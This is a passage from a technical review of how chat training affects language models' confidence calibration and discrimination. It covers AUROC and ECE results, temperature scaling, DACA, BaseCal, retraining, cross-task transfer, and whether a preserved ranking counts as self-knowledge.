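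For models that reason before answering, a base model's confidence may be a poor standard. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) repeated this kind of scoring with five Qwen3 models and their base versions, on mathematics, science and trivia questions. For every model and data set, the base model's confidence did worse than self-consistency, which measures how often the post-trained model reaches the same answer when it responds several times. The comparison uses two different signals, so it does not isolate the effect of chat training.

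### Three ways of training the same model

The strongest evidence that further training can improve the ranking comes from an experiment in *Know When You're Wrong*. The experiment trained a Qwen3 4B chat model further by three methods and did not include the base model. Each method ran for the same number of steps, with 5,000 examples from each of seven data sets.

The table gives the AUROC on each task. For the first four tasks, confidence is the probability of the chosen label. For the last three, it is the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct. AUGRC (lower is better) is calculated here from the accuracy and AUROC on each task, then averaged across tasks.

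| Task | Before training | Fine-tuning on examples | Reinforcement learning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, reading questions | 0.817 | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.761 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.803 | 0.847 | 0.786 | 0.803 |
| AG News, article topics | 0.750 | 0.842 | 0.700 | 0.751 |
| HellaSwag | 0.809 | 0.898 | 0.807 | 0.850 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.773 | 0.897 | 0.799 | 0.629 |
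| TriviaQA | 0.829 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.851 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 0.863 | 0.924 | 0.886 | 0.850 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.785 |
| Mean accuracy | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Mean AUGRC | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.052 |

Fine-tuning on examples raised AUROC on all seven tasks, even where accuracy did not rise. On TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908 while accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. The model had learned to rank its answers better, so post-training does not necessarily damage discrimination.

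The training was unusually well suited to producing this result. The examples covered the same data sets as the test and included answers labelled right or wrong, so the model could learn directly when to say "yes". Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions but seldom to judge its own answers. The practical benefit was smaller than one might expect from the rise in AUROC. When the researchers let each model consult documents for the roughly one-fifth of TriviaQA questions on which it was least confident, accuracy rose by 8.3 points for the fine-tuned model and 7.9 points for the original.

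After reinforcement learning, mean AUROC was practically unchanged and mean ECE was lower. These results do not support the claim in the researchers' abstract that reinforcement learning, like preference optimisation, made confidence less reliable. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. Its penalty for moving away from the starting model was very weak (coefficient 0.001), so the penalty does not explain why mean AUROC barely changed.

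That average combines two opposite changes. On the three tasks where the model judged its own answers, AUROC rose from 0.822 to 0.851. On the four tasks that used label probabilities, it fell from 0.795 to 0.778. The reward explains the difference well. It included a point for correctly judging an answer, which rewarded the model for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, but it gave no credit for being less certain of a wrong label. Some of the fall may also be due to accuracy, which rose on all four of those tasks.

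Preference optimisation had the lowest mean AUROC, but GSM8K accounts for almost all of the decline. Without that task, the mean was 0.812 before training and 0.811 afterwards. Higher accuracy cannot explain the fall on GSM8K, because although the model's overall error rate on the task dropped from 7.5% to 6.2%, the error rate among the more confident half of its answers rose from 2.1% to 4.7%.

The researchers sorted the answers to each task into ten equal groups by confidence. On BoolQ, the original chat model's average confidence rounds to 1.000 in nine of the ten groups, but accuracy rises steadily across those nine, from 65% to 99.7%. This supports the possibility, raised by the smaller Gemma model, that confidence can still rank answers usefully within a very narrow range near 100%. After preference optimisation, accuracy in the eight most confident groups stays between 92% and 96%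 without a steady rise, so most of the ranking near the top has gone, at least in the recorded values.

The poor discrimination on GSM8K may partly reflect how confidence was measured rather than a loss in the model itself. For self-evaluation, the researchers recorded only the 20 most probable tokens and counted a missing "yes" or "no" as having zero probability. If "no" was not among the 20, confidence was exactly 1, so all such answers were tied. More extreme probabilities would produce more of these ties.

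The preference data were also unusual because the rejected response for mathematics and trivia was blank, which trains a model to answer rather than leave the response blank. Developers normally use pairs of real responses, which might affect the ranking differently.

### When a model keeps giving the same answer

One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and treat disagreement between its responses as a sign of uncertainty. Chat training can weaken this method by making the responses too similar. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested this with the base and chat versions of Qwen3 14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA. Each model answered every question ten times, and responses with similar wording were grouped automatically.

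All ten of the chat model's responses fell into one group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model. The chat model's responses formed 3.6 groups on average, and the base model's formed 9.3. On the full set of 790 questions, the chat model's responses fell into one group on 40%. Disagreement is zero on those questions whether the repeated answer is right or wrong, so the AUROC of disagreement there is 0.5 by definition.

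Liu traced the change through two series of models with public versions from each stage of training. In the series from Mistral 7B to the chat model Zephyr, the share of questions with a single group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after fine-tuning on examples and 4% after preference optimisation. In the series from Llama 3.1 8B to Tulu 3, the shares were 0%, 0% and 0.5%, even though the last stage included both preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The loss of variety therefore depends strongly on how developers train the model. Both series stay far below the 28.5% of the Qwen3 chat model, whose developers have not published a version from the intermediate stage.

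Response length also affects the grouping. In a test of 50 questions, the share whose responses formed a single group fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the response limit from 40 tokens to 200. Longer responses can differ in wording while giving the same answer, so the grouping method accounts for some of this fall. A different method, which groups responses by meaning, found a single group for 79% of all 790 questions.

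Less variety does not prove that the chat model's ranking is worse than the base model's. The base model averaged 9.3 groups for every ten responses, so it gave a different response almost every time. Disagreement that is always high is no more useful for separating right answers from wrong ones than disagreement that is always zero. Losing variety hurts the ranking only if the base model disagreed with itself more on questions it got wrong. Comparing the rankings requires an AUROC for both models, not just the number of groups.

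Liu also tested token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over a response. It needs only one response, so repetition across responses does not affect it. On the 790 questions, the chat model's token entropy had an AUROC of 0.599 (95% interval 0.559 to 0.637), compared with 0.548 for disagreement. On the questions where all responses fell into one group, token entropy's AUROC was 0.603. Liu argues that chat training suppresses variety but leaves this signal largely intact.

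An AUROC of 0.599 shows that some ranking exists, but without testing the base model, nobody can tell how much was lost in training. The same is true of SOLAR, which had almost the same AUROC. Liu's other evidence is that average token entropy fell by only a third between the Mistral base model and Zephyr, but entropy measures the amount of uncertainty, and AUROC depends on how that uncertainty ranks the answers. Entropy could fall by a third on every question and leave AUROC unchanged, or fall mostly on the wrong answers and eliminate the ranking.

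The signal was also too weak to be of much use. A fitted correction reduced its ECE from 0.182 to 0.021, but the well-calibrated result contained almost no information about which answers were right. Its Brier score was 0.247. The chat model was right on 54.6% of the questions, so giving every answer a confidence of 54.6% would have scored 0.248.

Errors in marking may have lowered the measured AUROC, which would weaken this evidence against Liu's argument. A small language model marked the answers, and in a check, its marks matched TruthfulQA's reference answers 77% of the time. TruthfulQA is also an especially hard test, because many of the wrong answers are popular beliefs that a model can repeat with confidence. On 500 school mathematics problems, token entropy had an AUROC of up to 0.724, and answering only the more confident half of the questions raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%.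 But response length predicted errors better, with an AUROC of 0.849.

### Signals, training methods and closed models

The ranking comes closest to surviving chat training for two signals. One is a direct choice between "true" and "false", with other tokens excluded, which lost about a tenth of its advantage over chance in small open models. The other is the token probabilities of short factual answers, which matched the base model's in two of three pairs after rescaling. The ranking is least likely to survive for disagreement between responses, which cannot work as a signal when a model gives the same response each time, and for any signal that depends on the exact format of a reply.

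The evidence on training methods is thinner and comes from one 4-billion-parameter model that had already completed its chat training. Fine-tuning on examples can improve the ranking when the examples teach a model to recognise its own errors. Reinforcement learning improved it where the reward covered self-judgement and slightly worsened it elsewhere. Preference optimisation, tested with artificial preference data, worsened it most, particularly on one task. Measuring AUROC on fixed answers at every stage from base model to chat model would be more informative. This is possible with the Olmo 2, Zephyr and Tulu 3 series, whose developers publish a version from each stage.

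Outside researchers cannot compare the base and chat versions of the most widely used chat models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the base versions of their current GPT, Claude and Gemini models, among them GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Sometimes even the chat version's token probabilities are unavailable, as in the rheumatology study, where GPT-6 Sol could only state its confidence as a percentage. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 covered both versions of a closed model, but only for calibration. The developers could measure and publish AUROC for both versions of their own models without releasing the base versions.

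## Restoring calibration on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The third premise of the recoverability argument is that a correction can undo the distortion on the tasks people use the model for. Researchers have tested several corrections, which usually work well on new questions from the task used to fit them but less reliably on other tasks.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

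$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose post-training multiplied the logits in the question about the planets by 2.5. They would then be 2.5 for Venus, 0 for Mars, 7.5 for Mercury and 2.5 for Earth, and the chat model's confidence in Mercury would be 98.6%. Dividing them by a temperature of 2.5 restores the original logits and confidence of 76%.

In practice nobody knows what post-training did to the logits, so developers choose the temperature using questions with known answers, usually taking the value that gives the lowest average log loss. On the question about the planets, raising $T$ from 1 to 2.5 increases the loss from 0.01 to 0.28, because the model was right and is now less sure. If the right answer had been Venus, the same change would have cut the loss from 5.01 to 2.28. Raising $T$ to 2.5 therefore lowers the average loss if the model gets at least one such question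 wrong for every ten it gets right.

The fit needs enough labelled questions to measure how often the model is wrong. Suppose a chat model answers two-option questions with a constant confidence of 95% (a logit lead of 3) and is right 75% of the time. The correct temperature is 2.7. With only five labelled questions, the fitted value depends mostly on luck:

| Right answers out of five | Chance of this result | Fitted temperature | Corrected confidence |
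|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | approaches 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 40% | 2.2 | 80% |
| 3 | 26% | 7.4 | 60% |
| 2 or fewer | 10% | grows without limit | 50% |

One way around the problem is to use the same temperature for every task. Kadavath and colleagues did this for their RLHF model in 2022, using a temperature of 2.5 according to He and colleagues. In 2023, He and colleagues tested that temperature on Llama 2 Chat 70B, along with two corrections fitted to five labelled examples per task. The first was a fitted temperature, and the second was kernel density estimation, which compares how common each confidence level is among right and wrong answers.

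Neither fitted correction worked on all seven tasks. On OpenbookQA, a set of school science questions, both made the model's calibration worse. The constant temperature of 2.5 compared well with them because the model was generally overconfident, so any reduction in its confidence tended to help. But the best temperature could differ widely between tasks, so no constant could suit them all. This is a problem for the third premise because users' questions do not come labelled by task.

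### Fitting to the base model instead of to labels

He and colleagues also tried fitting the temperature without using the correct answers. They chose the value that brought the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's on the same questions, measured by KL divergence. With five examples per task, this was the only method that improved calibration on every task. Five questions provide little information about a model's accuracy, but each one gives a full set of base probabilities to compare with.

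The method works poorly when the two models choose different answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If the base model prefers B and the chat model chose C, the base model gives C a low probability. Changing the temperature can't make the chat model prefer B. It can only lower C's probability if it is raised, so the fit keeps raising it on such questions.

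An example with 100 two-option questions shows the size of the effect. The base model's confidence is 80% on every question and it gets 80 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The chat model's confidence is 98% (a logit lead of 4) on every question and it gets 84 right. The two models give the same answer on 80 questions, and 72 of those answers are right. On the other 20, the chat model is right 12 times and the base model 8 times. The base model gives the chat model's answer a probability of 80% when they agree and 20% when they disagree, which averages 68% over the 100 questions.

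| How the temperature is chosen | Temperature | Chat model's confidence | Chat model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 98% | 84% |
| Base probabilities, all questions | 5.3 | 68% | 84% |
| Base probabilities, only where the models agree | 2.9 | 80% | 84% |
| Right answers | 2.4 | 84% | 84% |

Fitting to all the questions replaces overconfidence with slightly greater underconfidence. The base model gave the disputed answers a 20% chance of being right, but 60% of them were. Dropping the disputed questions leaves an error of four percentage points, equal to the difference in accuracy between the two models.

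Luo and colleagues call the version that drops them DACA, for disagreement-aware confidence alignment. They also offer a proof that the best temperature on a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat model's answer less than an equal share of the probability. The result holds with two options but not always with four. If the chat model's logits are 0, 6, 7 and 0 and the base probabilities are 10%, 60%, 20% and 10%, the best temperature is about 5.5, because the base model's most likely option is a close second in the chat model. The weaker claim, that disagreement pushes the temperature too high, doesn't depend on the proof.

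The table gives some of the results. For MMLU, the researchers fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects and averaged the ECEs. MedMCQA is a set of questions from medical entrance exams.

| Chat model | Test | ECE, no correction | ECE, DACA | ECE, temperature fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3 8B | MMLU | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
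| Yi 1.5 34B | MMLU | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | MMLU | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3 70B | MedMCQA | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MedMCQA | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o | MedMCQA | 0.212 | 0.070 | – |

Across the 11 chat models that Luo and colleagues tested on MMLU, DACA had the lower ECE in four and the labelled temperature in seven. DACA's small lead over labels for Gemma does not show that base probabilities are a better guide than right answers. Each MMLU subject has only a small validation set, so chance distorts the labelled fit, though less than in the five-question example.

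Small test sets also inflate the ECEs that remain on MMLU. A subject has about 250 test questions on average, and with so few, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance. On MedMCQA, which has one large test set, both corrections bring the two open models in the table to an ECE of about 0.04.

OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so the researchers used the base version of Gemma 3 12B instead. This substitution works because DACA takes only one number from the base model. Two smaller base models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, did nearly as well, with ECEs of 0.080 and 0.078 compared with 0.070 for Gemma. The remaining error with Gemma may be underconfidence, as in the 100-question example, if GPT-4o is more accurate than Gemma.

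Luo and colleagues also tried more flexible corrections. Vector scaling adjusts each option's logit separately, and matrix scaling lets each corrected logit depend on all the others. On MedMCQA, neither did noticeably better than a single temperature for Llama 3 70B or Qwen2.5 72B, even with labels. So within one task, most of the miscalibration in these models behaves as if all the logits had been scaled by the same factor, as the sharpening premise predicts.

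### Using the base model's opinion of the answer

BaseCal (Tan et al., ACL, July 2026) relies much more on the base model. Its simpler version, described earlier, replaces the chat model's confidence with the base model's average token probability for the same answer. The second version avoids running the base model on every question. It uses up to 10,000 unlabeled questions to learn a linear map from the chat model's last hidden state (the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits) to the base model's. The base model's output layer then turns the mapped state into probabilities.

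Tan and colleagues report that BaseCal reduces ECE by an average of 42.9% compared with the best earlier methods that need no labels. The improvement is uneven, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B show. Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD, like TriviaQA, are sets of factual questions that the model answers in its own words.

| Data set | No correction | Temperature fitted to labels | Base model's probability | Linear map |
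|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.246 | 0.249 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.093 | 0.187 | 0.209 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.091 | 0.296 | 0.313 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.034 |

BaseCal calibrates the model almost as well as a temperature fitted to labels on TriviaQA and MMLU, but leaves it badly miscalibrated on the other three sets. Averaging over tokens probably explains much of this. If a name has four tokens, the base model may give the first a probability of 20% and the rest 99%, because the beginning of a name usually determines its end. The average is 79%, although the base model gives the whole name a probability of only about 20%. An inflated average can happen to match the accuracy on easier questions, but not on SQuAD, where the prompt left out the passages that the questions are about.

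The base model may also be the wrong reference for models that reason at length. The base model's confidence did worse than self-consistency for all five Qwen3 models in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*.

### Retraining the chat model

A developer with labelled questions can also train the chat model again. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, using 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. They attribute the original overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which a model trained on pairs of responses favours the preferred one far more strongly than people did, and then also favours one option too strongly when it answers a multiple-choice question.

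Xiao and colleagues' theory divides models into two regimes. A model in the calibratable regime can reach an ECE of zero without becoming less accurate, while a model in the non-calibratable regime has to give up some accuracy to improve its calibration. The boundary is the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can achieve, and calibratable models fall below it.

The boundary applies only to a network's own probabilities, so a later correction can still calibrate a model above it. For example, giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy brings ECE to zero at any level of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to find the boundary for a real architecture. Some of the theorems assume that a model can represent any distribution over responses, but such a model could be certain and right on every question, which would put the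 boundary at 100% accuracy and leave no models above it.

Training on the right answers alone reduced the average ECE of four chat models from 0.174 to 0.045 on new questions from the three data sets, and slightly raised their accuracy. Training on the question text as well raised accuracy much further, from 62% to 83% for the chat model Tulu 3 8B, but left its ECE at 0.090 even with an added penalty for miscalibration. Training a model on that penalty alone reduced its ECE almost to zero, but its accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

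### Which corrections show that information survived

A successful correction supports the recoverability argument only if the information came from the chat model. A temperature meets that condition because it is the same for every question in the task, so it can't identify which answers are wrong. It can slightly change how answers rank by confidence when there are three or more options, but any separation of right answers from wrong ones still comes from the chat model's own probabilities. This applies to DACA as well as to temperatures fitted to labels.

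BaseCal's simpler version does not meet the condition. The base model scores each answer itself, so it could give excellent confidence estimates even for a chat model that had lost all ability to estimate its own confidence. Retraining does not meet the condition either, because the 3,000 correct answers may add knowledge that the model had lost or never had.

Once trained, BaseCal's linear map uses only the chat model's hidden states, so it cannot draw on the base model's output for a new question. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the map had a Brier score of 0.150, compared with 0.147 for the base model and 0.180 for a temperature fitted by DACA, with similar ECEs for all three. Most of the base model's advantage was therefore available from the chat model's hidden states, although the chat model's letter probabilities did not reflect it. For Olmo 2 7B, the map recovered about 70% of the advantage.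 For Qwen2.5 7B, it recovered none and did slightly worse than the temperature.

Tan and colleagues conclude from the map's success that post-training does not entirely remove calibration information. That seems right for two of the three models. However, the map contains millions of fitted numbers, and the researchers trained it on thousands of questions from the same source as the test, so it could have learned which subjects are difficult. That would improve the Brier score without any information about particular answers.

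The best evidence from temperature alone comes from Luo and colleagues, who tested Tulu 3 models on MedMCQA. The models are all versions of Llama 3.1 8B, taken after successive stages of post-training.

| Last stage of training | ECE before DACA | ECE after DACA | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
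| Reinforcement learning | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

Preference optimisation added ten points of calibration error, and a one-parameter correction removed nearly all of it. The corrected Brier scores are nearly identical, so the later training stages seem to have done little or no damage to the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A change in accuracy could still hide a small loss. For example, if accuracy rose from 60% to 62%, the uncertainty part of the score would fall by 0.004, which could offset an equal fall in resolution. The series also begins after fine-tuning on examples, so it does not measure any damage that stage did to the base model.

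A corrected model can have a low ECE even if its confidence barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Luo and colleagues applied DACA to open questions from TruthfulQA by asking each model whether its own answer was correct and using the probability of "yes" as its confidence. For Qwen2.5 32B, ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.052, which they present as evidence that DACA works on open questions. But the corrected Brier score was 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.25 that 50% confidence in every answer would have scored. The correction had reduced ECE by making the model's confidence nearly uninformative. For the 14-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions, the corrected ECE was still 0.254 and 0.175.

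Plots for both DACA and BaseCal show that, at any confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, the answers that pass are more accurate after correction. For DACA this is almost automatic, because softening lowers the confidence of most answers, so fewer of them reach 0.9, and those that do are the ones the model was surest of. A developer could get nearly the same result by raising the threshold on the uncorrected model, much as Plaut and colleagues did when they chose thresholds from 20 labelled questions. Only a comparison at equal coverage, with the same share of answers passing before and after correction, would show whether the ranking of answers by confidence had improved.

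### Moving a correction to another task

The MMLU results for DACA don't show whether a correction carries over, because each subject had its own temperature. Xiao and colleagues tested this by fitting a temperature to their 3,000 mixed questions, then applying it to new questions from the same three data sets and to ARC-Challenge, which they had not used for fitting.

| Chat model | Familiar sets, before | Familiar sets, after | ARC-Challenge, before | ARC-Challenge, after |
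|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |
| Mean | 0.174 | 0.080 | 0.118 | 0.076 |

The temperature helped all four models on ARC-Challenge, and their average ECE afterwards was no higher than on the familiar sets. However, it removed 74% of Vicuna's error and only 12% of Olmo's. ARC-Challenge is also only somewhat unfamiliar, because OpenBookQA, one of the three fitting sets, covers similar topics in the same format.

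The temperature fitted to labels did worse when Tan and colleagues fitted it on one of the four sets of open factual questions and applied it to another. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE was 0.089 higher on average than with a temperature fitted to the right set, and in the worst case among their three models it was 0.216 higher. A fitted temperature depends on both the model's accuracy on the fitting questions and how sharp its probabilities are. If the model is 95% confident on two tasks but right 75% of the time on one and 60% on the other, it needs a temperature of 2.7 on the first and 7.4 on the second.

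In the same test, BaseCal's linear map did no worse when fitted to a different data set, but a borrowed temperature still left Llama with a lower average ECE. Across the four sets, that average is 0.384 without correction and 0.063 with a temperature fitted to the right set. Adding the published average loss of 0.089 from borrowing a temperature gives about 0.15, or 0.18 if that average includes each set paired with itself. The linear map averages 0.20 whether it is borrowed or not. Tan and colleagues describe temperature scaling as ineffective when accuracy differs between data sets, but by their own figures the borrowed temperature removed more than half of the original error.

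### A wrong scale or a lost ranking

When a correction fails on a new task, the confidence scale may be wrong, or the model's confidence may no longer rank its answers. These two failures affect ECE and AUROC differently. Suppose a developer corrects a chat model on a familiar task, so that its confidence is either 0.6 or 0.9 and matches its accuracy. The developer then uses the same correction on two unfamiliar tasks.

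| Task | Share of answers at 0.9 | Accuracy at 0.9 | Accuracy at 0.6 | ECE with the old correction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Harder questions | 40% | 75% | 33% | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Questions the model can't judge | 50% | 75% | 75% | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The harder questions produce more wrong answers, but right and wrong answers are each as likely as before to have high confidence. A few hundred new labels would be enough to fit another correction and give the developer a useful signal again. On the questions that the model can't judge, new labels would only show that every answer deserves a confidence of 75%. Yet the old correction produces a lower ECE on those questions, so someone who watched only ECE would worry more about the harder questions, even though that task is easier to repair.

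The transfer tests by Xiao and colleagues and Tan and colleagues report ECE without AUROC, so they can't directly distinguish the two cases. But Brier scores for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that both occur. Even with labels from WebQuestions itself, its corrected score there was 0.245, hardly better than giving every answer 50% confidence. The same method reached 0.170 on TriviaQA. Llama's confidence seems much less informative about whether its answers are correct on WebQuestions, and changing the temperature would not fix that.

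Hedna and colleagues measured calibration error and discrimination on a changing stream of questions, using the confidence that models state rather than their output probabilities. Their method, SECL, needs no labels. It prompts the original model to judge whether an answer is true, compares that judgement with its judgements of alternative answers, and trains the model to move its stated confidence towards the resulting signal in small steps. A detector starts a new round of training when the questions seem to have changed. The stream contained 500 questions each from school mathematics, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, in that order.

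| Chat model | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, reverse order | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of the true-or-false signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |

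ECE fell by more than half in all four models, but three of them became worse at ranking their answers. The ECE results also depended on the order of the tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, reversing the order more than doubled the remaining calibration error, so earlier tasks were still affecting the correction.

Hedna and colleagues also fitted temperatures to labelled answers, which gave a lower ECE than SECL. They object that this compressed a Llama model's confidence into a narrow range, from 0.44 to 0.56. But a narrow range is correct when a model's stated confidence hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, as with Llama 3.2 3B, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51.

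Phi 3.5 Mini is the clearest example of a correction that improved calibration but worsened discrimination. Its ECE fell from 0.251 to 0.110, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.600 to 0.521, which is close to chance. The original model's true-or-false signal had an AUROC of 0.675 on the same questions, so the model had information about which answers were correct that the corrected percentages did not reflect. A user deciding which of Phi's answers to check would have done better with the original, overconfident percentages.

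## Whether a preserved ranking is self-knowledge

The last premise of the recoverability argument is that a model whose confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones has information about whether its answers are right. The term "self-knowledge" can mean three different things here.

The weakest claim is that the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, contain information about whether an answer is right. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the activations. A stronger claim is that this information reaches the output probabilities, so that their AUROC is above 0.5. The strongest is that the model can use the information, by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong or by saying how sure it is.

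A model calculates its logits from its last-layer activations, so any information in the output probabilities is also in those activations. But the success of Tan and colleagues' linear map on Llama 3.1 8B suggested that activations can also hold information that is not in the probabilities.

A model's stated confidence can also leave out information that its output probabilities contain. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered multiple-choice medical exam questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The probability of the chosen letter had an AUROC of 0.70, while the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance.

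### Metacognitive bias and sensitivity

Psychologists studied the same problem in people long before language models existed. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish metacognitive bias, a person's tendency towards high or low confidence, from metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's right judgements from wrong ones. In one of their examples, a woman gets 60% of general-knowledge questions right. She gives each right answer a 90% chance of being correct and each wrong answer an 80% chance. She is badly overconfident, but someone who knew this pattern could use her ratings to identify every error.

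In these terms, the recoverability argument is that chat training increases a model's metacognitive bias but does not reduce its sensitivity. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models.

The best argument for calling a preserved ranking self-knowledge is that researchers already infer metacognition in people and animals from the match between confidence and accuracy, without first establishing how the brain produces the confidence. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) takes this view and counts any internal signal that separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones as metacognitive monitoring, even if the model has no separate mechanism for examining itself. He also accepts that his own signal, the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, measures fluency.

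Cacioli measures the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

$$\text{share} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\, \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the outcome, in bits, and $I$ is the average reduction in that entropy from learning the confidence. The base model in the 100-question example is right 75% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Once its confidence is known, the average entropy is 0.72 bits, so confidence removes 11% of the uncertainty. Confidence also removes 11% for chat model A, but none for chat model B.

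On 5,000 trivia questions, the share was 30% for the base version of Llama 3 8B and 26% for the chat version, with AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.833. On a second set, Natural Questions, the chat version's share was slightly higher, at 15.7% against 14.5%. Across the four models that Cacioli tested, those with a higher share also gained more accuracy from abstaining when confidence was low. The two rankings were identical, but with only four models that would happen by chance one time in 24.

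These measurements are sensitive to mistakes in marking. Cacioli's earlier versions used an automatic marker that missed 53% of one model's correct answers because it often failed to find the right name inside a longer sentence. After he corrected the marking, the Mistral chat model fell from the highest share of the four to the third highest, and the results no longer supported his earlier claim that less accurate models had more informative confidence.

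Fleming and Lau attach two conditions to using AUROC as a measure of metacognition. One is that sensitivity depends on performance, since nobody can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. They therefore recommend comparing a person's sensitivity with the best possible at that level of performance. The usual method requires questions with two possible answers, and Cacioli explains that it gives meaningless results for open-ended questions. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* examined 17 measures and found none that was best on every criterion.

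The more important condition here is Fleming and Lau's assumption that all the questions are about equally difficult, so that any variation in confidence comes from the person answering. Tests such as MMLU don't meet this condition because they mix easy and hard questions on many subjects.

### What an outside observer could predict

A question about the capital of France is clearly easier than one about the capital of a medieval duchy. Even someone who knows nothing about a model can guess that it will probably fail when a question involves a rare name, an obscure topic or a long calculation. The model's confidence could follow the same cues and produce a good AUROC. It could also just be higher in subjects where the model does well, as in the geography and law example.

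Researchers can test this by training a predictor that sees only the question and comparing its AUROC with that of the model's own confidence. If the two are equal, the ranking may reflect only the difficulty of the question. Calculating AUROC within one subject removes differences between subjects, but questions within the subject still vary in difficulty. Cacioli came closest to this by dividing his trivia questions into four broad areas. Confidence was least informative in science and technology for every model, so a single figure for the whole set hides variation between areas.

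*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimated how much of the success in predicting a model's errors comes from the question alone. After controlling for this, it found that the model's own contribution was much smaller than earlier studies had reported.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model does. They trained two large chat models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, to predict whether a model's answers to MMLU questions would be correct. When the two models saw the answers as well as the questions, Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, which helps it notice a wrong answer regardless of which model gave it.

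When the predictors saw only the questions, Llama scored 77.6% and Qwen 78.2%. This tie is weaker evidence than it appears, because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, and a predictor that always expected Llama to be right would have scored about the same.

Their comparisons of AUROC are more informative. Qwen3 8B, trained on the past successes and failures of eight models, predicted which of Llama 3 70B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.849. Llama's own judgement of its answers, measured by the probability of "yes", reached only 0.584, but Llama had no training for the task. In a fairer test, Qwen3 8B predicted its own errors with an AUROC of 0.835 after training on its own record and 0.867 after training on the records of all eight models. This shows that predicting errors depends heavily on things models have in common. The gain does not prove that other models' records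 are more useful than a model's own, because the second version also saw more examples.

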